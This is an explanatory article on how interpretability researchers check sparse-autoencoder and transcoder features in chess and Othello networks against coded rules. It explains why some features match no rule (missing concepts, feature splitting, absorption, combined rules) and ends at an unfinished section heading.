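# Features in game-playing networks that match no known human concept

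## What is a feature of a game-playing network, and how is it checked against a rule?

Programs such as AlphaZero play board games with neural networks, whose skill depends on millions of learned numbers that carry no labels. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a network computes. A common approach is to split the network's internal activity into thousands of parts, called features, and look at the positions in which each feature is active, or "fires". Board games suit this work unusually well because a few lines of code can check millions of positions for something specific, such as a knight on f3. In rule-based validation, researchers write a guess about a feature's meaning as a coded test, or rule, and score how well the feature's firing agrees with it.

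Some features fail every such test. Suppose a researcher has a chess network, 10,000 positions and a list of about 900 rules, and one feature fires on 300 of the positions. No rule on the list, whether for a piece on a particular square, a check, a pin or anything else, comes close to picking out those 300. The feature may be junk, the list may be too short, or the network may be responding to something in chess that players have never described.

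### The networks

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from only the laws of each game. Its network takes in a position and returns a policy, which is a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win) (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A tree search uses both to explore lines of play, favouring moves that it has tried less often, that the policy rates as likely and that have led to good values. The program plays against itself, and training then moves the policy towards the search's choices and the value towards the actual results. Because the search improves on the network's raw output, the new games are slightly better than those already in the training data (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021, *Acquisition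 of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*).

DeepMind built AlphaZero, and most outside researchers work on its open-source recreation, Leela Chess Zero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added over 100 points to Leela's rating and helped it beat Stockfish, the usual champion among chess engines, in several computer tournaments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level even with search switched off.

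Other studies use small language models that read games as lists of moves and never see a board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, work with two of these. The chess model learned from 16 million human games on the website Lichess, and it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. (In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any line of enemy discs that they trap between two of their own.)

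The training data limits what a strange feature could represent. AlphaZero and Leela play better than any human, so their networks could in principle contain chess knowledge that people lack. The Othello model was trained only on random play, which does not reward learning strategy, so Karvonen and colleagues did not test it for any. Maia-2, a chess network used in several recent studies, learned to predict the moves of human players at a given rating, including their mistakes, so a strange feature in it might well reflect a common human error.

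### From activations to features

Each layer of a network turns the position into a long list of numbers, called activations. The Leela network that Lin and colleagues studied has 15 layers and carries 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares from one layer to the next. The small language models carry 512 numbers at each step of the move list.

Reading a network's neurons one at a time mostly fails to reveal its features, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen in tiny artificial networks, including one that had to fit five features into two dimensions. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which does little harm as long as few of the features are active at once. Superposition may not be the only cause.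 A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), points out that neurons also end up with mixed meanings when the feature directions do not line up with the neurons, and that mixed neurons appear even in networks with capacity to spare. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

Neurons make poor units of analysis. Lin and colleagues asked three chess players to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistent each unit's activations were. Neurons averaged 2.05, and features from a transcoder (explained below) averaged 4.15. The panel was small, and one player's chess rating was only 1000-plus, but the gap is wide.

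A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find better units. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations for one position. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the space of activations, and its strength in this position is $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is zero or positive. The offset $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every position. To get the strengths, the autoencoder multiplies the activations by a table of learned weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The set of features is called a dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features on activations of 512 numbers, so there are far more features than dimensions, and most features must be zero in any one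 position.

The training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is what keeps them there:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means an average over the training activations. The distance $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2$ measures how far the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is from the real one. The term $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$ adds up the strengths of all the features, so every active feature increases the loss. The researcher picks $\lambda$, and a larger value gives fewer active features and a less accurate rebuilt activation.

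This loss doesn't refer to chess. The features are only numbered, so somebody has to find out afterwards what each one responds to. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes the goal as a one-to-one match between features and interpretable concepts, but the loss rewards only copying the activations accurately with few features. If another way of dividing up the activations gives a lower loss, training will favor it.

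*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) develops the transcoder, which is trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, again with few active features. A transcoder's features therefore describe a step in the network's computation, while an autoencoder's describe the network's state at one point.

### Rules, laws and concepts

A rule is a function that takes a board and returns true or false. Karvonen and colleagues call it a "board state property" and write it as $g: \{\text{game board}\} \to \{0,1\}$. Most of their chess rules state that a particular kind of piece is on a particular square, such as "a white knight stands on f3". With 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, there are 768 of these. About 140 more cover matters such as check, pins, forks (one piece attacking two others), castling rights and the squares to which a piece can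 legally move. They chose these from their own knowledge of chess and from earlier work on AlphaZero, and they acknowledge that the list may leave out important concepts.

A rule used to check features is a test that a researcher wrote. It need not concern the laws of the game, which determine which moves are legal, but it may. For example, 64 of Karvonen and colleagues' rules return true when a given square is a legal destination. Cao and colleagues use the word "rules" differently, for the laws of Othello themselves, under which a disc must go on an empty square, trap at least one enemy disc and be played in turn.

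Even a careful rule can miss the players' concept it is named after. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a study of Maia-2, codes 172 chess concepts as true/false functions. Its function for "king danger" returns true if the enemy attacks five or more of the squares next to the king. A king in the corner has only three neighbouring squares, so the function always returns false for it, even when checkmate is one move away. A castled king on g1 has exactly five, so the function returns true only if the enemy attacks them all. A feature that tracked what players mean by a king in danger would score badly against this rule.

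Jiao and colleagues also deliberately left out anything that code cannot compute from the current board without searching ahead, such as plans. Another limitation is that each rule must return true or false. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of look-ahead in Leela, takes its concepts from the handwritten evaluation function of an old version of Stockfish, in which king safety and mobility are numbers on a continuous scale. To turn such a number into a true-or-false rule, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and the network may not use the same one.

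Two practical choices also affect whether a feature is matched to its rule. The first is the point of view used in the rule. Karvonen and colleagues found that features usually track "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned", so a rule coded by colour can fail to match a sensible feature. They avoided the problem by reading activations only when White was about to move. The second choice is whether to score whole boards or single squares. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on a network that handles each square separately. Some of the transcoder's features made little sense from a list of positions but became clear once the researchers could see which squares were active.

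Researchers can start the check from a rule or from a feature. Karvonen and colleagues fixed their list of rules in advance and searched the dictionary for the feature that best fitted each one. Lin and colleagues started from a feature, studied the squares where it was most active, and wrote a rule to fit. Their published table covers only features for which they had an interpretation to test, so it doesn't show how many features have no interpretation.

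### Scoring a match

In an invented example, a rule is true on 500 of 10,000 positions. A feature fires on 100 of the positions, and the rule is true on 95 of those 100.

Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the rule holds: 95 out of 100, or 95%. Recall is the share of the rule's cases on which the feature fires: 95 out of 500, or 19%. The F1 score combines the two in a way that stays low if either one is low:

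$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.19}{0.95 + 0.19} \approx 0.32$$

So when this feature fires, the rule is almost certainly true, but the feature does not fire in four-fifths of the cases where the rule is true. Real features can have an even larger gap between precision and recall. Lin and colleagues describe one that fires on the square from which the network's preferred move starts, with a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 1.7%. They suspect that low recall usually means their rule is coarser than the feature.

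All of this depends on what counts as firing. A feature's strength is a continuous number, and researchers normally count it as firing when the strength passes some fraction of the highest value they have seen for it. Lin and colleagues use 10%. Karvonen and colleagues try ten thresholds from 0 to 90% and keep the best, which is typically 0, 10 or 20%. Suppose that the invented feature above had a threshold of 20%. Moving the threshold might do this:

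| Threshold (share of maximum strength) | Firings | Firings on which the rule holds | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 240 | 60% | 48% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 100 | 95 | 95% | 19% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 100% | 6% | 0.11 |

Raising the threshold never increases recall, but it usually raises precision because weak activations tend to be noisier. A researcher who wants the best F1 would choose 0% here, and one who wants to be sure the rule holds when the feature fires would choose 50%. Jiao and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using AUC, the probability that the feature is stronger on a random position where the rule holds than on a random position where it does not.

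There is no standard score at which a feature counts as matched, so the same feature could pass in one study and fail in another. Karvonen and colleagues use two summary scores: board reconstruction, which requires a precision of at least 95%, and coverage, which averages the best F1 found for each rule. Lin and colleagues present features with precision as low as 64.5% as validated, arguing that complicated tactics are hard to code exactly.

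Of the rules on the list, "the player to move can give check" has the highest F1 for the earlier feature that fires on 300 positions out of 10,000 (again, the numbers are invented). The rule is true on 2,000 positions, including 90 of the 300, which gives a precision of 30%, a recall of 4.5% and an F1 of about 0.08. Another rule, "the player to move has a queen", reaches a precision of 90%, but a feature that fired at random would do as well, because the rule is true on 9,000 of the 10,000 positions.

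This is an unmatched feature: it agrees well with no rule on the list, and the term implies nothing about why. Lin and colleagues could not interpret some of their own features, and they suggest that the replacement layers may copy the network imperfectly, that some features may need more than one direction to describe, and that their own grasp of whole-board patterns may fall short. Across the field, the possible explanations are these:

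- The feature is a dictionary artifact, which comes from how the autoencoder or transcoder was trained and not from anything the network computes.
- Players know the idea perfectly well, but nobody coded a rule for it, or the coded rule draws the line somewhere else.
- The feature covers a fragment of one rule, or pieces of several, so that no single rule fits it.
- The feature tracks something other than the position, such as the move number, a character in the text of the game or the move that the network is about to choose.
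- The network is wrong about something, and the feature is part of the mistake.
- The feature expresses a novel concept, something that the network represents and uses, that is true and useful in the game, and that lies outside the human vocabulary of concepts that expert players have named or can readily state.

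## What do existing rule-based scores do with a feature that matches nothing?

The most commonly used scores start from a list of rules and look for features that fit them, so a feature that fits no rule has no effect on the result. Some researchers instead start from a feature and look for a rule that describes it, but they have mainly published rules for features they already understood. Only one study, a master's thesis on a small version of Othello, comes close to counting the features that nothing on its list explains.

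### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a better way to compare methods of training autoencoders. Until then, researchers had judged an autoencoder by how accurately it copied the activations and how few features it needed, or by their impression of some examples. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 autoencoders on their chess model and over 500 on their Othello model, using four training methods and two dictionary sizes. All of them used activations from after the sixth of each network's eight layers. They then scored the chess autoencoders against the 768 piece-on-square rules and the roughly 140 strategy rules, and the Othello autoencoders against 128 disc-on-square rules.

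Their first score, coverage, needs a yes-or-no version of each feature:

$$\phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t \cdot f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$ for the activations $\mathbf{x}$, and $f_i^{\max}$ is the highest strength on record for that feature. The threshold $t$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The function $\phi_{i,t}$ equals 1 when the feature fires and 0 when it doesn't. Coverage is then

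$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of rules, $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of rules on it, and $F_1(\phi_{i,t}; g)$ measures how well the firing of feature $i$ agrees with rule $g$. For each rule, the two "max" signs pick out the feature and threshold that fit it best. The rest of the formula averages these best scores. If a list has three rules, and the best features for them reach 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, coverage is 0.5.

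The second score, board reconstruction, measures how much of the board a person could recover from the features alone. Karvonen and colleagues first went through 1,000 games and noted, for each feature, every rule on which it had a precision of at least 95%. They then took 1,000 new games. Whenever a feature fired in one of these, they predicted that all of its high-precision rules were true, and they compared the predictions with the real board:

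$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{t}\, F_1(P_n,\, B_n)$$

$N$ is the number of positions from the new games, $P_n$ is the full set of predictions for position $n$, $B_n$ is the real board in that position, and $t$ is again the firing threshold. F1 here compares many predictions with a single board, whereas in coverage it compares one feature with one rule over many boards. Suppose a board has 20 pieces to find, and the features predict 18, 17 of them correctly. Precision is 17/18, recall is 17/20, and F1 is about 0.89.

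The table gives the best scores Karvonen and colleagues found for the piece-on-square and disc-on-square rules. The first row comes from autoencoders trained on a network of the same design but with random weights, so the network had learned nothing about either game. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations. Researchers fit one probe per rule to labelled positions to measure how much information about the board the activations hold.

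| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random-weight network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(An appendix to the same paper gives lower chess scores for the trained network, 0.41 and 0.67, and doesn't explain the difference.)

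The probes show that the chess network's activations contain almost all the information about where the pieces are, but the autoencoder's features divide this information differently from the rules. Karvonen and colleagues found many features that fire for a combination of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a feature has high precision for both pieces, which helps reconstruction. It also misses most of the other positions with a knight on f3, which lowers coverage.

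The random-weight row suggests that a good score mostly reflects something that the network learned. This is less true of some individual strategy rules:

| Rule | Coverage, trained network | Coverage, random-weight network |
|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player to move can capture en passant (a special pawn capture) | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 |
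| A piece is pinned (it cannot move without exposing its king) | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player to move has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 |

A network with no chess training does almost as well as the trained one on the last two. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some rules correlate with the move number or with patterns in the text of the game. For example, players usually still have their queens early on, so a feature that fires in the first 20 moves will match the queen rule well. Frequent rules are also easy to match by chance. If a rule is true in 90% of positions, a feature that fires on every position has an F1 of 0.95.

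For the same reason, Karvonen and colleagues did not count pieces that were still on their starting squares. With those pieces counted, a dictionary from the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52. Leaving them out cut the score to 0.01. A feature can therefore match a rule without the network representing what the rule describes, so researchers need a baseline to detect this.

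### What happens to an unmatched feature

The invented feature in the previous section fires on 300 positions out of 10,000. Its best F1 is about 0.08, on the rule "the player to move can give check". In Karvonen and colleagues' best chess dictionary for that rule, another feature reaches 0.54, so the 0.08 does not affect the coverage score. The invented feature's highest precision is 90%, on "the player to move has a queen". Board reconstruction requires 95%, so the feature makes no predictions there.

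Deleting this feature from the dictionary, or adding a thousand more like it, would change neither score. A small exception is that a weak feature counts towards coverage if every other feature is even worse on some rule. A dictionary with one perfect feature for each rule and 7,000 features of pure noise could have a coverage of 1.

Coverage uses only the best-fitting feature for each rule, so with 768 piece-on-square rules and 8,192 features, at least 7,424 features (91%) don't affect the score. Many of these may be the second-best or third-best fit for some rule, or may never fire, so the 91% can't be read as the share of features that are unmatched. The published scores don't separate these cases from features that fire regularly and fit no rule.

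Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions", since the researchers decide what goes on the list. They also mention that many of their features respond to surface details of the game's text, such as particular characters, but they don't say how many.

None of this is a serious flaw when the scores are used for their original purpose, comparing training methods. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good by the older measures, while the larger ones scored higher on both coverage and reconstruction. But a larger dictionary also offers more candidate features for each rule, and neither score penalizes features that match no rule.

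Other researchers have since reused the method. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses the same 768 chess rules and the same definition of coverage. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies both scores to a newer kind of autoencoder and four older kinds, and finds no significant difference among the five when about 150 features or fewer are active at a time. Dictionaries with the same two scores could still differ greatly in how many of their features match nothing. In their 2026 study of Maia-2, Jiao and colleagues also start from a list of concepts and select features associated with the ones they want to strengthen.

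### Starting from a feature

Lin and colleagues took the opposite approach with Leela Chess Zero. They trained a transcoder for each of the network's 15 layers, and a similar replacement for each layer's attention, the part that moves information between squares. Each of these 30 replacements has 16,384 features, for a total of 491,520.

They checked each hand-written rule on up to 1,000 of the feature's activations in a random set of positions, with the firing threshold at 10%. These are some of the best results:

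| Feature fires on | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | Transcoder | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's own pawns | Transcoder | 100% | 100% |
| The enemy queen, with information coming from the player's own queen | Attention | 98.5% | 100% |
| The square where the network's preferred move ends | Transcoder | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| An enemy piece that one of the player's pawns can capture | Transcoder | 97.0% | 86.6% |

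The fourth rule is unusual because it describes the move the network prefers rather than the board, so the researchers had to run the network to check it. A list of facts only about the position, like Karvonen and colleagues' list, could not have included this rule, and without it the feature might have seemed to have no explanation.

Precision figures from 1,000 activations are fairly reliable, because chance alone would rarely move one by more than three percentage points. The selection of features is a bigger problem. The paper's table covers 21 features, about one in 23,000. Lin and colleagues describe it as non-exhaustive and don't claim to have drawn the features at random, and several come from the paper's case study of a single position. The table shows that Leela has some features with clear meanings, but it can't show how common they are.

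The procedure also filters out unmatched features before scoring starts, because the researchers write no rule for a feature they cannot interpret. Lin and colleagues call for a systematic classification of features, partly to find out what makes some of them hard to interpret.

Their human ratings avoid this problem, because a player can judge a feature without a rule. The three players rated the units blind, scoring how consistent each one was and how complex it seemed. Consistency averaged 4.15 out of 5 for transcoder features, 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for neurons. Complexity averaged 2.25 for transcoder features, 2.54 for attention features and 1.45 for neurons.

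An unmatched feature could do well on such a test, because players might rate it as highly consistent if the positions that activate it most strongly all shared a pattern, even one that no player could put into words. The paper gives only an average rating for each type of feature and doesn't compare the ratings with the rule scores, so readers can't identify features that players found consistent but that matched no rule.

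### A sample instead of a selection

Monroe and colleagues came closer to a fair sample. They trained a transcoder on two middle layers of Maia-3, a chess network that predicts which move a human of a given rating will play. Because they had no room to show all 8,192 features, they annotated the first 20 from each layer. Features are numbered arbitrarily, so they describe these 40 as an "approximately unbiased sample".

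Many of the annotations describe patterns familiar to chess players, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, or a king in danger of checkmate on the back rank. Others are stranger. One feature fires on an empty square next to a rook in the corner, and another responds to either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn, which have no obvious connection. Among 38 of the 40 features, the annotations describe six as not interpretable and a seventh as not fully interpretable.

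Six out of 38 is 16%, but with a sample this small, the true share for these two layers could easily be anywhere from about 7% to 30%. Monroe and colleagues chose these layers partly because early investigation suggested they were among the most interpretable, so other layers may be worse.

Monroe and colleagues wrote their annotations by hand and did not code them as rules, so these features are also not "unmatched" in the strict sense. Several annotations contain words like "usually" and "often", including one that describes the player's own knight, "usually under attack". A rule that required an attack on the knight might give that feature a low score. The 16% counts features that people could not describe after looking at their strongest examples, and the share that would fail a coded test could well be higher.

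Monroe and colleagues write that some of their features correspond to "lesser-known patterns that capture meaningful variation", but they don't say which ones. The empty square next to a cornered rook may be an example. Chess books have no name for it, but any beginner could understand it and a programmer could code it in a few lines. A pattern like this is missing from most lists of rules because nobody thought to include it. That is very different from chess knowledge that people lack, and there is no particular reason to expect such knowledge in a network that learned to imitate human players.

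### How many features match nothing?

None of these chess studies reports what share of a whole dictionary fits no rule. The closest figures come from Othello.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) scored every neuron in a layer, though they studied ordinary neurons rather than dictionary features. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs that move flipped. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other 1,135 (55%) didn't meet that threshold. Singh and colleagues suggest that these neurons probably take part in computations spread over many neurons or computations that don't follow rules.

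In a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) did the same kind of analysis on dictionaries. Zhang trained a transcoder and an autoencoder for each layer of a six-layer network that plays Othello on a 6×6 board. Each has 8,192 features, although most of the features in most layers never fire. The list had about 700 rules, covering things such as the discs on each square, recent moves, flips and legal moves.

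For each feature, Zhang trained a decision tree that could combine up to ten of these rules, and counted an F1 of 0.90 or less as "not interpretable". The thesis reports how many features scored above 0.90 in each layer. Subtracting them from the number analyzed gives the share that did not:

| Layer | Transcoder features without a good tree | Autoencoder features without a good tree |
|---|---|---|
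| 1 (first) | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 39% |
| 3 | 32% | 36% |
| 4 | 51% | 36% |
| 5 | 42% | 41% |
| 6 (last) | 29% | 57% |
| All layers | 33% | 50% |

Zhang's headline figures are lower. They come from a second analysis that also tried random forests, which combine the answers of 100 trees. Neither a single tree nor a forest passed 0.90 for 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of autoencoder features. Part of the gap exists because forests succeed on some features where single trees fail. But this is true of only 7.7% of autoencoder features, so by these figures single trees should fail on about 28% overall, whereas the per-layer counts imply 50%. The thesis doesn't explain the discrepancy.

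Several choices in the method affect these numbers. A tree that combines ten rules is far more flexible than a single rule, so a one-rule test would leave more features unmatched. Zhang notes that many of the deep trees in the last layer are too complicated for people to understand, even when they fit well. The analysis also excluded features with fewer than three examples of firing, which made up more than a quarter of the live transcoder features and over a fifth of the live autoencoder features.

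The scores may also overstate how well the trees do on ordinary positions. Zhang trained the trees on balanced samples, in which firing and non-firing examples are about equally common, and any scores measured on such samples would be too high for features that rarely fire. Suppose a tree catches every firing of a feature and raises a false alarm on 5% of other positions. Its F1 on a balanced sample is 0.98. If the feature fires on only 1% of ordinary positions, false alarms outnumber real firings there by about five to one, and F1 drops to 0.29.

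Zhang calls the features on which both methods fail "Feature Insufficient", meaning that the list of rules is missing something. The test shows only that these 700 rules don't predict when the feature fires. A feature that came from a quirk of the dictionary's training would give the same result, so the test can't establish that the list is incomplete.

The network learned from random games, so its training did not encourage any strategy. Even so, between 13% and 50% of its analyzed features are unmatched, depending on the dictionary and counting method. A large number of unmatched features is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned strategic ideas unknown to people.

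The missing figure for chess matters because it would help researchers decide whether an unmatched feature is worth studying. If half of Leela's features fit no rule on a long list, a researcher would need a strong reason to study any one of them, but if only one in a thousand fit none, each would deserve a close look. Researchers would also need the same figure for a random-weight network, to see how many features match or fail to match by accident. With half a million features and 21 published rule checks, nobody can yet say whether unmatched features are common or rare in Leela.

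## Which ordinary causes leave a feature without a matching rule?

A feature can track a familiar concept and still match no rule. The list of rules may omit the concept, the rule may be broader than the feature, or the researcher may have written it from the wrong player's perspective. Checking for these problems takes little effort, and most of the checks reuse activations the researcher already has, so it makes sense to run them before considering more unusual explanations.

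### Concepts missing from the list

Karvonen and colleagues' chess list has no rule for passed pawns, which are pawns with no enemy pawn ahead of them on their own file or either neighbouring file. Club players know the concept, and a few lines of code could test for it, but a feature that tracked passed pawns perfectly would match no rule on the list.

Their Othello list covers only the colour of the disc on each square, so it leaves out stability. A disc is stable if the opponent can never flip it, as with any disc in a corner. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to the Othello network, and Zhang credits this work with finding features for stability. The list also leaves out facts about moves. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that use the network's activations to separate legal from illegal moves and to distinguish the ways a move can be illegal. A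 feature for "this square is empty, but a disc here would flip nothing" would match none of the 128 disc rules.

The simplest check is to score the feature against someone else's list, such as Jiao and colleagues' 172 chess concepts, or to show a good player the positions that activate it most strongly. A longer list produces more matches by chance, so the researcher should confirm any new match on fresh positions. The researcher can also score the feature against machine-written rules.

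### Rules that are broader than the feature

The Leela feature for the starting square of the network's preferred move, with its recall of 1.7%, would correctly mark that square in only about 17 of 1,000 positions. Several of the other features that Lin and colleagues checked have the same problem in a milder form (the F1 scores here follow from their precision and recall):

| Feature fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
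|---|---|---|---|
| The square where the network's preferred move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% | 0.03 |
| Squares of the same colour as the one under the player's own king | 100% | 8.6% | 0.16 |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| The player's own rook or queen, about to fall to a skewer (here, a check that exposes the piece behind the king) | 71.5% | 11.6% | 0.20 |

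Sorting features by F1 would leave all four unmatched, even though the first is clearly related to the rule. Its precision is 88.0%, while a feature that fired at random would have a precision of about 1.6%, because only one square in 64 is the starting square of the preferred move. Comparing precision with how often the rule is true will catch such cases.

The next step is to try a range of thresholds. A cut-off below Lin and colleagues' 10% might recover some of the missing cases, but it can't recover all of them, because their transcoders keep only the 30 strongest features on each square and set the rest to zero. If recall stays low, the researcher can divide the rule's cases by the piece that moves, the square or the stage of the game. For example, a feature that fires only when the preferred move is a king move would have a recall near 100% within that group.

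Sometimes the network has only a rough version of the rule. Karvonen and colleagues' linear probes had an F1 of 1.00 for "the player to move is in check", but only 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins. They take this as a sign that the network doesn't represent forks and pins as single directions, and they don't know whether it represents them another way. A dictionary feature is also tied to one direction, so it probably wouldn't match the fork rule much better than the probe does.

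### Feature splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how autoencoders trained on language models represent a simple concept, the first letter of a word. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has two or more narrower features in a larger one. For example, one dictionary had separate features for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a lowercase l.

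The chess equivalent might be one feature for passed pawns on the left half of the board and one for those on the right. Each has perfect precision for the rule "there is a passed pawn on this square", but a recall of only about 50%. If $k$ features share a rule's cases equally and never fire outside them, each one has a recall of $1/k$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \frac{1}{k}}{1 + \frac{1}{k}} = \frac{2}{k+1}$$

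When a concept is split equally between two features, each scores 0.67, and when it is split among ten, each scores 0.18. Lin and colleagues suspect that splitting is one cause of their low recall. Equal splitting alone would reduce recall for the starting-square concept to 1.7% only if the concept were spread over about 59 features.

Combining the sibling features reveals a split. Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier that could use only $k$ features and increased $k$ by one at a time. When an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For the letter L, F1 jumped when the classifier went from one feature to two.

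### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire in some cases it seems to cover, and a more specific feature carries the general information instead. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", which has its own feature. The direction of the "short" feature includes a small part of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that part, ablating the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

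A feature for a general concept can fail to fire when a more specific concept that implies it is present, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four made-up features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one could occur only together with a second, the autoencoder's feature for the second stopped firing whenever the first was present.

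The training loss rewards merging two concepts into one feature. Suppose a chess network has one direction for "the player to move can capture the enemy queen" and another, at right angles to it, for "a knight can make that capture". If both features fire with a strength of 1, they add 2 to the sum of strengths in the loss. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2 (about 1.41), which lowers the loss without reducing accuracy.

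Here is what absorption might do to the general feature over 10,000 invented positions. In 400 of them exactly one piece can capture the enemy queen, and the dictionary has specific features for captures by a queen and by a knight:

| Piece that can capture the queen | Positions | General feature fires | Specific feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Rook | 60 | 60 | none exists |
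| Bishop | 60 | 60 | none exists |
| Knight | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Pawn | 20 | 20 | none exists |

The general feature now fires in 140 of the 400 cases, giving it a recall of 35% and an F1 of 0.52. It seems to represent "a rook, bishop or pawn can take the queen, but a queen or knight can't", which makes no sense as a chess concept. On the same rule, the knight feature scores 0.26 and the queen feature scores highest, at 0.67, so even choosing by coverage score would select a feature that represents only half of the concept.

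To find absorption, a researcher can collect the cases where a linear probe detects the concept but the general feature does not activate, and then look for another feature that does. Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if ablating this other feature had a much larger effect than ablating any other, so their counts are probably too low. They still found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Absorption is partly a product of the dictionary's training, but the information that the general feature seems to lack is present in the network.

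The method needs a good probe, so it suits piece locations better than forks. On piece locations, the gap between Karvonen and colleagues' probes and their dictionaries is wide enough that splitting and absorption could both be common.

### Combined rules

A feature may also match only a combination of rules. In another invented example, the player to move has a knight on f3 in 2,000 of 10,000 positions and a castled king in 3,000, and both are true in 900. A feature fires in 850 positions, of which 820 satisfy both rules and 30 satisfy neither.

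| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knight on f3 | 96% | 41% | 0.58 |
| Own king castled | 96% | 27% | 0.43 |
| Both | 96% | 91% | 0.94 |

A list of 900 rules has about 400,000 pairs, which a computer can search easily. It also has about 121 million triples, so many that some will match the feature by chance. The researcher should therefore test the best matches on positions not used in the search.

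Decision trees search more efficiently because they add one condition at a time and keep only the ones that help. Each path through a tree joins its conditions with "and", and the whole tree joins the paths with "or". Singh and colleagues point out that their four-question trees may miss a neuron that depends on five conditions.

Some features do need a rule that covers more than four squares. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on a small Othello network and traced one feature back to the earlier features that activate it. The feature represented the discs on six squares, and its three strongest inputs came from three different moves of the game, so no single-disc rule could match it well.

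### The wrong viewpoint

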